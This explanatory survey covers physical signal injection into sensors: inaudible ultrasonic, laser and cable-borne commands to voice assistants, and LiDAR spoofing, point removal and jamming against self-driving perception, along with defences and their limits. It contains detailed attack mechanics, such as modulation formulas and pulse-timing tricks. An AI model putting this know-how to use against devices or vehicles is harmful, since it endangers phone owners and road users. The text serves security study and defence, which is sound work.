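# Signal injection into multimodal perception and defences based on consistency between sensors

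## Sensors, sensor fusion and injected signals

In a signal injection attack, someone sends a physical signal, such as ultrasound, laser light or radio waves, that makes a sensor report something that is not there or miss something that is. These attacks matter for phones, cars, drones and robots because they act on what their microphones, cameras and other sensors record. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) played voice commands to an iPhone as ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear (above about 20 kHz). The commands woke Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and made it start a FaceTime call, which would let the person at the other end see and hear the phone's surroundings. The same method put another phone into airplane mode through Google's assistant. The team tested 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems, and the attack's maximum range varied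 by device from 2 cm to 175 cm.

Newer phones are still vulnerable to inaudible commands. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent such commands through a table top to six smartphones lying on it and reported median activation success rates above 89.8%.

A voice-controlled phone has little besides sound to rely on. A car may carry cameras, laser scanners and radar, so a fake signal in one of them could conflict with what the others record. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in their survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), observe that papers on sensor attacks commonly recommend this kind of cross-verification. The recommendation assumes that some of the sensors remain trustworthy. Judging it requires some knowledge of how a sensor produces a reading and what the system then does with it.

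### From stimulus to data

When someone speaks into a phone, the sound wave bends a thin membrane in the microphone. The membrane and a fixed plate form a capacitor, so the bending changes the capacitance and produces a small alternating voltage. Together they are the transducer, the part that turns a physical stimulus into an electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens the signal, a filter removes unwanted frequencies, and an analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) measures the voltage at regular intervals and outputs each measurement as a number. The whole path from the stimulus to the data the model receives is one channel.

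In a typical phone, the filter should remove everything above 20 kHz, and the converter takes 44,100 samples a second, which can represent frequencies only up to about 22 kHz. A command carried on ultrasound can still get through because the microphone and amplifier come before the filter and distort the ultrasound, which leaves a copy of the command at ordinary speech frequencies. The converter digitises this copy like any other sound. Software then drops segments that are too quiet, waits for the wake word and converts the speech that follows into text, often on a remote server.

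Other sensors differ mainly at the front. Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK*, a survey from 2020, count more than 370 types of sensor on record, but most of them share amplifiers, filters and converters, so a trick that works on a microphone's amplifier may also work on a thermometer's. They describe each component by a transfer function:

xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the signal that enters component i, nᵢ is the noise that mixes with it, and xᵢ₊₁ is what the next component receives. An attacker adds a term aᵢ at one or more stages, chosen so that the final measurement takes the value they want. Every component treats its input as valid, so no later component separates aᵢ from the real signal. Yan and colleagues call this a "chain of blind trust".

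Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, review over 80 studies of attacks and defences involving electromagnetic interference. They describe each sample from the converter as a function of the input voltage, a clock that sets when the converter measures, and a reference voltage against which it measures. Interference with any of the three can change the converter's output.

Cryptography does not help at this level. It can prove that a message came from a particular chip and arrived unaltered, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) point out in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself. A sound wave carries no cryptographic signature, so a microphone that encrypts its output will encrypt an injected command along with everything else.

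### Cameras, LiDAR, radar and inertial sensors

Microphones and cameras are passive sensors, which means they take in whatever sound or light reaches them. A camera focuses light onto a grid of light-sensitive cells, each of which produces a signal that grows with the light falling on it. The resulting image is rich in colour and detail but contains no direct measurement of distance.

LiDAR and radar are active sensors that emit a signal and measure the response. A LiDAR sends short infrared laser pulses and times their reflections. The light travels to the object and back, so the object's distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. A wall 10 m away returns the pulse after about 67 nanoseconds. Each reflection yields one point in space, and the set of points is called the point cloud. Anyone who can send a similar pulse at the right moment can add a false point.

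Automotive radar transmits a radio wave whose frequency sweeps upwards. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen, and the difference between the two frequencies grows with the object's distance. The radar uses changes in the echo from one sweep to the next to measure how fast the object is approaching or receding. Radar works well in fog and rain, but its resolution is much coarser than that of a camera or LiDAR.

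Inertial sensors measure the motion of the device that carries them. In the common silicon versions, an accelerometer measures how far a tiny suspended mass shifts under acceleration, and a gyroscope measures how rotation deflects a vibrating mass. Navigation software adds up these readings over time to track speed and heading, so a small false rotation rate grows into a large heading error if it persists.

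A modality is a kind of sensory data, such as images, sound or LiDAR points. Two cameras are two channels of the same modality.

### Perception and fusion

A perception model, usually a deep neural network, turns raw images and point clouds into a description of the scene that a steering system can use. According to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, a camera detector usually outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" and a confidence score. A planning module uses these detections to choose a path, and a control module steers and brakes to follow it. Each module relies on the output of the one before it, so a false obstacle can make the car brake.

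Sensor fusion combines several channels into one estimate or one set of detections. Khan and colleagues distinguish two main designs.

*Early fusion* merges the data before detection. A calibration matrix, which encodes the relative position and orientation of the two sensors, projects the LiDAR points onto the camera image, and a network then processes features from both. The network can learn combinations of features that are not available from either sensor alone, but this requires heavy computation and precise calibration.

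*Late fusion* runs a separate detector on each modality and merges the results. The system projects a LiDAR box into the image and pairs it with a camera box if the two overlap enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes each have an area of 100 units and share 60, they cover 140 in total, so their IoU is about 0.43. They count as the same object at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.5.

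Vehicles also use fusion to locate themselves, for instance by combining satellite positioning with inertial readings. All of these designs produce an estimate. A consistency check instead raises an alarm when data that should agree do not, and a system can use fusion without such a check.

### What counts as signal injection

In signal injection, the sensor's output does not match the scene in front of it. Several other attacks produce similar results by a different method, and which defences could work depends on the method.

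An *adversarial example* is an input optimised to make a learned model misread it, although the sensor recorded it correctly. *MetaGuardian* (2025), a paper on protecting voice assistants, cites CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music. The microphone records the song exactly as the loudspeaker plays it, but the speech recogniser misinterprets it. In its taxonomy, the US standards institute NIST calls altering an input to change a system's response "evasion". SecurityWeek reports NIST's example of confusing lane markings that mislead a self-driving car.

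A *printed patch* is a physical adversarial example. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks in which a sticker on a traffic sign makes a camera-based detector misclassify or miss the sign. The sticker is a real object that the camera records accurately, so a test of the camera's hardware would find no fault.

*Jamming* overwhelms the real signal until no usable measurement remains, as when intense ultrasound blinds an ultrasonic distance sensor. It is hard to distinguish from signal injection because both can make a sensor miss objects. Most authors classify an attack by the attacker's aim, calling it denial of service if the aim is to make the output unusable and spoofing if the aim is to produce output that looks legitimate but is wrong.

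*Tampering with stored data* happens after the converter has digitised the signal. An attacker might alter the recordings used to train a model, which is a form of data poisoning (NIST, 2025). Forging digital messages is a similar attack. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen mention fake radio messages that report a wrong tyre pressure and set off a car's warning light. They leave such attacks out of their survey because cryptography can easily protect a digital interface.

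Pointing a hairdryer at a temperature sensor raises the reading by actually heating the air at the sensor. Yan and colleagues count this as a change to the measured quantity, not as an attack on the sensor.

Some attacks combine the categories. Xiao and colleagues describe attacks that inject a signal into a sensor and optimise that signal, using the methods used for adversarial examples, until the perception model makes the mistake the attacker wants.

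### Out-of-range and cross-field signals

An out-of-band signal is one that a sensor responds to but was not designed to measure. Xiao and colleagues sort these responses into two kinds.

Out-of-range signals are of the right physical kind but have the wrong strength or frequency. Excessive strength leads to saturation: beyond some input level the output stays at its maximum, so a bright laser can blind a light sensor. Frequency causes trouble in several ways. Ultrasound in a microphone is one example, and imperfect filters that let a strong unwanted signal leak through are another. A third way is aliasing in the converter. If the converter takes ωₛ samples a second and the input has frequency ω, the samples can look like those of a much slower signal with frequency

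ωₐ = |ω − kωₛ|

where k is the whole number nearest to ω/ωₛ. At 1,000 samples a second, a vibration of 1,010 Hz is indistinguishable from one of 10 Hz.

Cross-field signals are of a different physical kind from the one the sensor is meant to measure. Sound at a gyroscope's resonant frequency shakes its suspended mass, which produces false rotation readings. Laser light can make a microphone's membrane move as speech would. Wires inside a device act as unintended antennas for radio waves, most strongly when their length is near a quarter of the wavelength. Heat could in principle be used too, but Xiao and colleagues know of no attack that has done so, since heat is hard to send over a distance and slow to change.

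The terms "cross-field" and "out-of-range" describe steps in the chain more than whole attacks, because one attack can include both. In some radio attacks on microphones, the signal enters through the wiring (a cross-field step), and the amplifier then shifts it down to audible frequencies (an out-of-range step).

LiDAR spoofing fits neither kind. The attacker sends the type of infrared pulse the sensor was built to receive, so Xiao and colleagues class the signals as in-band and exclude such attacks. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen also exclude them, but their reason is that the false signal has to win a race against the true reflection. Yan and colleagues include LiDAR spoofing among attacks on sensors. It is signal injection in the sense used here, because the LiDAR reports an object that is not there, and it shows that better filters and shielding could never be a complete defence.

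### Attackers and their aims

Most studies assume an attacker who cannot touch the target or install software on it but can buy the same model and examine it beforehand. The attacker in *DolphinAttack* may hide a loudspeaker near the victim's desk or carry one past, and the transmitter in *SUAD* sits under the table. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose assumptions that favour their own attack, which may exaggerate how practical it is. As of 2019, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen knew of no publicly reported out-of-band attack outside a laboratory.

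An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the inner workings of the target and black-box otherwise. These terms can be ambiguous because they can refer to different parts of the system. For a learned model, white-box access usually means knowing its parameters, which lets the attacker calculate how a change in the input will change the output. For a sensor, it means knowing details such as a gyroscope's resonant frequency. Xiao and colleagues classify ultrasonic commands as black-box at the sensor level because the commands exploit a distortion common to microphones in general. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows which check the system runs as a defence and designs the signal to pass it.

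An attacker may want a perception system to detect an object that does not exist, miss one that does, or place one in the wrong position. An attacker targeting a voice assistant wants to issue a command. Zhang, Luo and colleagues stress that a sensor error matters only if it survives fusion and the later modules and changes how the vehicle behaves. Flight controllers, for example, withstand most of the rapid oscillations that sound can induce in a drone's gyroscope, according to Xiao and colleagues.

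### How studies measure success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack has its intended effect, so it can depend heavily on how a study defines that effect. Zhang, Yan and colleagues tested 89 synthetic voices on an iPhone 4s whose Siri they had trained on a different voice. The success rate was 100% if success meant that Siri recognised a spoken command to place a call, but only 39% (35 voices) if it meant waking Siri, because Siri checks the wake phrase against its owner's voice.

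The false-alarm rate of a consistency check is the share of attack-free comparisons that it flags. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms if the check runs often. A check that compares two sensors ten times a second makes 36,000 comparisons an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 360 false alarms an hour.

Many checks output a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean data. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A defence can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose every attacked sample scores higher than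 99% of the clean samples but lower than the remaining 1%. The AUROC is then 0.99, but any threshold that limits false alarms to 0.1% of clean samples catches no attacks.

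## Inaudible commands to microphones

A microphone can record ultrasound as speech because its output is not exactly proportional to the sound that reaches it. This nonlinearity hardly matters for ordinary speech, but loud ultrasound makes the microphone produce new, lower frequencies. An attacker can shape the ultrasound so that those frequencies form a voice command.

### How ultrasound becomes speech

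An ideal microphone would multiply the incoming sound x by a constant. A real one also adds a small amount of x squared, so its output is closer to

y = a₁x + a₂x²

where a₂ is much smaller than a₁. Higher powers of x contribute too, but Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, point out that they are usually weaker than the square.

Suppose the attacker wants the microphone to record a message m(t), scaled so that it stays between −1 and 1. They use the message to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, just as an AM radio station varies the strength of its radio wave. If the carrier has frequency f, the sound that reaches the microphone is

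x(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft)

All the energy in this signal lies close to f, so people cannot hear it. The term a₁x is still ultrasound, and the microphone's low-pass filter removes it. The squared term behaves differently. Since cos²θ = ½(1 + cos 2θ), it equals

a₂x² = (a₂/2)(1 + m)² + (a₂/2)(1 + m)² cos(4πft)

The second part lies around twice the carrier frequency, and the filter removes that as well. The first part no longer contains the carrier, and it expands to

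a₂/2 + a₂m + (a₂/2)m²

The constant a₂/2 makes no sound. The term a₂m is the message at its original frequencies, and (a₂/2)m² is a weaker term proportional to the message's square. These last two terms pass through the filter and reach the converter.

If the message is a 1 kHz tone and the carrier is 25 kHz, the transmitted ultrasound contains 24, 25 and 26 kHz, all inaudible. Substituting m = cos(2π·1000t) into the expression above gives a 1 kHz tone with amplitude a₂ and a 2 kHz tone with amplitude a₂/4. The 1 kHz tone comes from the differences between adjacent transmitted frequencies (25 − 24 and 26 − 25), and the 2 kHz tone comes from the difference between the outer two (26 − 24).

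The strength of the recorded command grows with the square of the ultrasound's amplitude, so doubling the amplitude makes the command four times as strong. Quiet ultrasound therefore has almost no effect, and the attack weakens quickly with distance.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed DolphinAttack, measured the effect on a Nexus 7 tablet. They transmitted a 400 Hz tone on an ultrasonic carrier, and the tablet recorded it along with unwanted tones at 800 and 1,200 Hz. At some carrier frequencies the unwanted tones were stronger than the 400 Hz tone, and speech recognition failed. The formula above only approximates a real microphone, because it limits the 800 Hz tone to a quarter of the strength of the 400 Hz tone.

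### The 2017 experiments

Two groups independently used this effect to control voice assistants in 2017. Song and Mittal ran their tests in a closed meeting room of about 6.5 by 4 metres. An Android phone 3 m from the loudspeaker carried out the command "OK Google, turn on airplane mode" in all 50 attempts. An Amazon Echo smart speaker carried out "Alexa, add milk to my shopping list" in 40 of 50 attempts at 2 m. Song and Mittal attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic that covers its microphone. Increasing the power about 2.6 times extended the range on the phone by only about 60%.

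DolphinAttack covered many more devices, mostly at shorter range. Zhang and colleagues placed each device in front of the loudspeaker in a laboratory with about 55 dB of background noise. They targeted each device's most responsive microphone, which favours the attack, but counted an attempt as successful only if the assistant recognised every word.

The results depended heavily on the hardware. An Echo responded from 165 cm, whereas an iPhone 6 Plus woke only at 2 cm and did not recognise the command that followed. Two iPhone SEs with the same specifications gave similar results, so an attacker could rehearse on a phone of the same model as the target's.

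Background noise also reduced the attack's success rate. The team played recorded noise around an Apple Watch and gave it an inaudible command to turn on airplane mode. The command worked every time at office noise levels, 80% of the time at café levels and 30% of the time at street levels. The shorter wake phrase "Hey Siri" still worked 90% of the time at street levels.

### Longer range and other routes

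An attacker cannot extend the range just by turning up the volume, because loudspeakers are also nonlinear and at high power begin to make the hidden command audible. According to *Inaudible Voice Commands* by Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), which shares its title with Song and Mittal's paper, the earlier attack achieved its range by becoming partly audible.

LipRead, a system built by Roy and colleagues, divides the command among an array of 61 small ultrasonic speakers. Some play only the carrier, and each of the others plays a narrow band of the command's frequencies. A speaker that plays a narrow band can leak only the differences between frequencies in that band, which are too low for people to hear well. The complete command forms only at the microphone, where the signals from all the speakers add up. Roy and colleagues chose the bands to keep the combined leakage below the threshold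 of human hearing, and they measured it at 5 to 10 dB below that threshold.

With this array, half of the attempts to wake an Amazon Echo succeeded from 24 feet (about 7.3 m). The maximum range was 27 feet for Siri and 30 feet for a Samsung phone. The attack also worked from outside a house through open windows, but not when the doors and windows were closed. According to *MetaGuardian*, a 2019 study by the DolphinAttack group reported 100% success at a longer distance, 19.8 m.

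*Solid surfaces.* Ultrasound can also travel through a table to a phone lying on it, which avoids objects that would block sound in the air. SurfingAttack used this route in 2020. Liu and colleagues argue that it neglected dispersion, in which waves of different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds. In a thin plate, the speed grows roughly with the square root of the frequency, so a wave at four times the frequency travels about twice as fast. Parts of the command therefore arrive at different times, and the distortion grows with distance.

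SUAD, their own attack, compensates for this. It estimates the phone's distance from the sound the phone makes when its owner puts it down. A speech model then generates a command with the opposite distortion, so that passing through the table roughly restores it. SUAD's median activation rate was at least 89.8%, while SurfingAttack reached at most 74% on the same phones. On a wooden table, SUAD still succeeded half the time at 158 cm and SurfingAttack at 110 cm. On fibreboard, the distances were 113 cm and 45 cm. The speech model was trained on recordings from the same table materials used in the tests, so SUAD's advantage could shrink on an unfamiliar table. Doubling the thickness of a wooden board from 10 to 20 mm reduced SUAD's success rate from 84% to about 33%.

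*Light.* LightCommands (2020) used a laser instead of sound, varying its brightness to follow the voice signal. Liu and colleagues put its range at 110 m, far beyond any of the ultrasonic attacks, but the attacker needs expensive equipment and a clear line of sight to the microphone. The attack does not rely on the squared term in the microphone's response, because the brightness already varies at speech frequencies.

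Many phones no longer have a headphone socket and carry headset audio through the charging port. In *GhostTalk*, Wang, Guo and Yan (2022) exploited this with a modified charging cable, which an attacker might fit to a rented power bank. The cable delivers the command as a voltage on the headset microphone line, without using sound, so background noise doesn't affect it. The cable also carries the assistant's spoken replies back to the attacker, who can ask for private information and hear the answer.

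GhostTalk succeeded in every trial on nine phones from five manufacturers. The newest phone ran Android 11. In a listening test, 20 volunteers compared ordinary recordings with injected ones. They said they could not tell the two apart in 150 of 200 comparisons, and they picked out the injected one in only 30.

### Keeping ultrasound out of the microphone

A microphone's built-in filter comes after the squaring, so a useful filter must weaken the ultrasound before that step. The squaring that makes loud attacks effective also helps such a filter, because halving the ultrasound's amplitude reduces the recorded command to a quarter of its amplitude.

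Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that do not respond to ultrasound, and cite the iPhone 6 Plus as a phone that resists the attack well. For phones already in use, they propose a circuit ahead of the filter that detects modulated ultrasound, recovers the command from it and subtracts that command from the recording.

*MetaGuardian* describes a 3D-printed attachment that fits over the microphone. Ultrasound makes the air in the attachment's small cavities resonate, which absorbs much of the sound's energy. A single cavity works only over a band 1 to 2 kHz wide, but cavities placed very close together interact and cover a wider range. In simulations, three of them let through less than 15% of the ultrasound between 16 and 40 kHz.

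The researchers tested the attachment against three ultrasonic attacks on nine devices. With it fitted, every attempt from the maximum ranges reported for those attacks failed, as did more than 93% of attempts from half a metre. The devices still recognised all the ordinary commands in the test. The paper does not report how often the same attacks succeeded without the attachment, so some of the failed attempts might have failed anyway.

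Because the attachment is opaque, it should also stop laser attacks, though the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured how much light from a laser pointer passed through it but did not try to inject a command. The attachment does not protect against radio interference, which enters through the wiring. It may also disable useful functions, since some voice assistants use ultrasound to detect gestures or people nearby.

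### Detecting the squared residue

A detector could instead check the recording for the m² term, which ultrasonic commands leave but a person's speech does not. LipRead includes such a detector, which needs only software.

The human voice consists of a fundamental frequency and its multiples, the harmonics. Each occupies a band about 20 Hz wide. When the microphone squares the message, frequencies within each band combine to create sound at their differences, which fall between 0 and 20 Hz. People produce almost no sound in that range, since the fundamental frequency of a voice is above 50 Hz.

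Measuring the energy below 50 Hz was not enough. Fans, air conditioning and wind also produce low frequencies, and an attacker can make the residue fainter by transmitting more quietly. Roy and colleagues therefore combined three measurements:

- the energy below 50 Hz
- the correlation over time between the energy at the lowest frequencies and the energy around the voice's fundamental frequency, since a residue of the voice should grow and fade with it
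- the skew of the waveform, since m² is never negative and pushes the recording towards positive values.

The researchers also tried to defeat their own detector. An attacker might transmit −m² as ordinary low-frequency sound to cancel the residue inside the microphone. The two signals would have to match almost exactly there, but low-frequency sound and ultrasound change differently on the way, and the attacker cannot measure those changes. Adding noise could hide the correlation, but it raises the energy at low frequencies, which is itself a warning sign. The researchers tested 4,000 altered attacks, 3,500 with random noise and 500 with more carefully designed distortions. The voice assistant still understood the command in all of them.

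The detector's reported overall precision was 97% (the share of its alarms that were real attacks), and its recall was 98% (the share of attacks it caught). Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. The recordings contained seven hours of attacks and five hours of genuine speech. If the test samples had the same proportions, the detector flagged roughly 4% of genuine commands, or about one false alarm a day for someone who gives 25 commands a day.

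The results may not carry over to other microphones. *MetaGuardian* recorded one attack command 30 times on several devices and calculated features similar to LipRead's. The skew differed by up to 81% between devices, and the attack passed as genuine speech on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Xiaomi 14 and a Pixel 8 Pro. *MetaGuardian* merged the features into a single score, a simpler test than LipRead's, and the paper was also promoting a competing product. Even so, a threshold tuned on one microphone could fail on another. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that every attack must leave a detectable trace.

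Evidence for other audio detectors is weaker. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on ten recordings, and it correctly labelled all 14 test recordings, but 14 is too few to estimate an error rate.

A device with several microphones could detect attacks by comparing their recordings. Air absorbs ultrasound much faster than audible sound, so an ultrasonic command should lose more strength between two microphones a few centimetres apart. Roy and colleagues found that this comparison distinguished attacks reliably until they transmitted from two opposite sides at once, which evened out the difference. They suggest that an extra microphone for ultrasound would be simpler, since it could detect the attack signal in the air.

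All of these detectors look for signs of ultrasound, so they are poorly suited to attacks that use light or a cable. Wang and colleagues tested GhostTalk against three liveness detectors, which try to distinguish a live speaker from a recording. They injected 100 speech samples into an iPhone X, and two detectors accepted every sample as live. The third, Void, accepted 40%, although its developers had reported that it caught every inaudible command in their tests. When Wang and colleagues reduced the sampling rate of the injected audio, Void's acceptance rate rose to 81%, while that of one of the other detectors fell to 63%.

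### Disrupting the command

Detection may come too late if the assistant has already carried out the command. SUAD is instead designed to make the command unintelligible. The phone's speaker continuously plays a faint high-frequency signal, and an attack causes the microphone to convert that signal into noise at speech frequencies.

The squared term explains how this works. Let the phone transmit a disturbance δ(t) on a carrier of frequency g. When an attack arrives on a carrier of frequency f, squaring the sum of the two signals produces, among other terms,

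a₂(1 + m)δ cos(2π(f − g)t)

If f and g are close enough, this noise overlaps the hidden command. Without an attack, the disturbance has no second carrier to combine with, so it stays at high frequencies, apart from a very faint δ² term, and an ordinary spoken command remains clear.

Liu and colleagues trained the disturbance to make a speech recogniser get more than 70% of the characters wrong. They varied the timing and frequency of the attack during training because the phone has no advance information about either. The defence blocked more than 98% of attempts with each of SUAD, SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack when the attacker was 50 cm away. The owner's spoken wake phrase still worked when the team played it 100 times during attacks.

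According to the formula, the noise moves away from speech frequencies as f and g move apart, yet Liu and colleagues report success rates above 98% at every attack frequency they tried. They did not test an adaptive attack. Some people might also hear the defence, which transmits at 18 kHz. Zhang and colleagues avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz in their own attack because children can still hear them.

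### Speaker verification and current devices

Siri checks the wake phrase against its owner's voice, but not every assistant does. In 2017, the Amazon Echo woke for anyone who said "Alexa" clearly. Where there is a check, it normally covers only the wake phrase, so it can stop a stranger from waking the assistant but not from giving it commands once it is awake.

It also has trouble with imitations. An attacker without a recording of the owner can try many synthetic voices. In the DolphinAttack test, 35 of 89 such voices woke Siri. The attacker can do better with a recording. Zhang and colleagues built "Hey Siri" from fragments of other words, such as "city" and "carry", and both of their versions woke an iPhone 4s. SUAD's speech model needs only about five seconds of the owner's voice.

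GhostTalk avoids the voice check. Its cable imitates a headset button press, which opens the assistant without a wake phrase, even on a locked phone. Wang and colleagues found that the phones then generally accepted commands in any voice.

A matching voice does not prove that the owner is speaking, so a voice assistant would need other evidence, such as throat vibrations or lip movements. The assistant, including one built on a language model, could also limit the damage from a false command by asking for confirmation on the screen before a payment or another risky action.

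Recent tests suggest that manufacturers have not removed the underlying weakness. Liu and colleagues attacked six phones through a table, including the Samsung Galaxy S24 and the Huawei Mate X6, both from 2024. *MetaGuardian* lists all nine of its test devices, among them the iPhone 16 Pro, the Pixel 8 Pro and the fifth-generation Echo Dot, as compatible with the ultrasonic attacks it reproduced, but does not give success rates for unprotected devices. Neither study covers phones released after 2024. The smart speakers that *MetaGuardian* surveyed from Amazon, Apple, Xiaomi and Huawei do not give outside software access to the recorded audio, so only the manufacturer could add a detector such as LipRead's.

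## False signals in LiDAR, cameras and motion sensors

A LiDAR converts the delay Δt between a laser pulse and its reflection into a distance, d = cΔt/2. A pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds late places a point 15 m farther away, because light travels about 30 m in that time, or 15 m each way. A basic LiDAR accepts any infrared pulse of the right wavelength as a reflection, so an attacker can control where a point appears by controlling when the pulse arrives.

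### Placing a false point

The simplest attack picks up the LiDAR's pulse and sends a copy back. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, date this relay attack to 2015 and note that it cannot create a point closer than the attacker's own device. Suppose the device is 10 m from the LiDAR. The pulse takes about 33 ns to reach it and the copy takes just as long to return, so the false echo arrives after 67 ns at the earliest and produces a point 10 m away. A point at 5 m would require an echo after 33 ns, so the device would have to fire at the same moment as the LiDAR, before detecting the pulse.

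Later attacks predict the pulses instead. Older LiDARs fire in a fixed sequence, so an attacker who detects one pulse can work out when the next ones will leave. Shifting a false pulse by a few nanoseconds moves the point it creates nearer or farther. Sending it during another laser's turn changes the point's height, and waiting until the sensor has rotated slightly changes the point's horizontal angle. With enough pulses, the attacker can arrange the false points into a shape. Each false pulse also has to be stronger than the true reflection, because many LiDARs by default keep only the strongest return from each shot.

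### From 60 points to thousands

A perception model may not detect an object even when an attacker injects points in the shape of one. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Apollo, an open-source self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, detect a nonexistent obstacle just in front of the vehicle. They began with indoor bench tests of a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating LiDAR with 16 lasers that most later studies also use. Their laser could inject about 100 points, of which about 60 were stable, all within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees, whereas a real car nearby can return as many as a thousand points.

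The team added the false points to point clouds that Baidu had recorded on roads in California and ran Apollo's detector on the result. The false points did not produce an obstacle when the team replayed them unchanged, moved them to 100 different angles around the vehicle, or tried 100 random shapes of 160 points each.

Cao and colleagues then optimised the points against the detector in an attack called Adv-LiDAR. Apollo divides the area around the vehicle into a grid, and its neural network estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle and gives a confidence score for the detection. The researchers assumed full knowledge of this network and adjusted the false points to raise both values at the target position. They allowed only changes that the laser could produce, such as rotating the group of points around the LiDAR, moving it nearer or farther, or changing its height.

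A standard optimiser often got stuck because tiny changes in position made the network's output jump up and down, while larger changes had little overall effect. The researchers therefore ran the optimiser from many starting positions spread over the target area, which raised the average success rate for 20, 40 and 60 points from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the success rate was about 75%, partly because the detector counted real reflections from the ground as part of the obstacle.

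The same false points kept working over the next 1.5 seconds of recorded driving, on average more than 75% of the time. In Baidu's simulator, they made a car brake from 43 km/h to a stop within a second and kept another car waiting at a green light. The simulation did not include vehicle physics, so the cars did exactly what the software planned. Cao and colleagues did not test the attack on a road.

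Better equipment soon increased the number of points attackers could inject. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports injecting 200 stable points on the same type of LiDAR. PLA-LiDAR, an attack described in the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), can inject thousands of points in a chosen shape and position to create a fake object or hide a real one.

With improved optics and electronics, Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points into a VLP-16 LiDAR, enough to draw a recognisable person, a car and written text. An attacker with that much control does not need to find weaknesses in a particular detector. However, they found it feasible to inject a chosen shape into only one of nine LiDARs, the VLP-16. Earlier injection studies had also relied on the VLP-16, so their success rates may not apply to other models.

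### Making real objects disappear

Hiding a pedestrian may be more dangerous than inventing one, since a false obstacle usually makes a car stop. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, developed a removal attack that exploits two ordinary features of LiDAR processing. The sensor keeps only the strongest return from each laser pulse, and the software discards points that are too close to the sensor, typically within several tens of centimetres. The attacker sends a strong false echo that seems to come from inside this zone. The sensor keeps it instead of the pedestrian's weaker reflection, and the software then deletes it, so no point remains.

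The attacker can place these echoes at any distance inside the discarded zone and needs no knowledge of the perception model. In bench tests, the attack covered a horizontal angle of 45 degrees on a VLP-16. At distance d, an angle θ spans a width of 2d sin(θ/2), so 45 degrees spans about 7.7 m at a distance of 10 m, which is wider than two traffic lanes.

The researchers modelled this capability and applied it to several perception systems. In three systems that fuse camera and LiDAR data, the detection rate for obstacles fell by 43% to 76%. Outdoors, they used a laser up to 10 m from the LiDAR to remove pedestrians from the point cloud. When they attacked a car moving at 5 km/h, 92.7% of attempts removed 90% of the obstacle's points, which was their threshold for success. They showed the resulting collisions, with a pedestrian and a stopped vehicle, only in a simulator.

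*High-frequency jamming* does not require the attacker to synchronise pulses with the LiDAR. After each shot, the LiDAR can detect a reflection for a fraction of a microsecond. If the interval between the attacker's pulses is shorter than that, at least one arrives during every detection period. The LiDAR keeps a false pulse instead of the true reflection and calculates a distance from the time the false pulse happened to arrive. The real object's points therefore scatter at random along the laser beams. The attack combines jamming with signal injection, because the LiDAR misses real objects and reports points that are not there.

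Sato and colleagues removed more than 5,000 LiDAR points from a 10 by 10 m area, which they estimate is enough to hide five cars. An earlier attack with a continuous laser had hidden only a metal plate about 40 cm wide, for less than four seconds. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes a jammed point cloud as almost random noise, but proposes recovering the scene from the LiDAR's more detailed internal signal.

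### Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprints

Newer LiDARs have two features that help several of them operate close together without interfering with each other. Both features also make attacks harder.

*Timing randomisation* varies the interval between shots. If the LiDAR fires 100 ns earlier than the attacker expects, the false point appears 15 m farther away than intended. This error changes from shot to shot, so the false points do not form the shape the attacker planned. Sato and colleagues found that timing randomisation defeats synchronised attacks, including the removal attack from *You Can't See Me*. It does not stop high-frequency jamming, which works without predicting when the LiDAR will fire.

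A *pulse fingerprint* lets the LiDAR recognise its own light. Manufacturers do not publish the details, but researchers believe that the LiDAR sends two pulses with a particular gap between them and accepts only echoes with the same gap. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes the original jamming attack as having very limited effect on such LiDARs.

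The same paper presents a stronger version of the jamming attack, which fires pulses faster so that the right gap occurs by chance more often. The laser overheats if it fires too fast for too long, so the new attack fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the part of the scene that the attacker wants to hide. This allows more than 25 times as many pulses per second with the same laser. On all three LiDARs tested, the attack removed at least 96% of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. Unlike the original attack, it requires the attacker to know when the LiDAR scans each direction.

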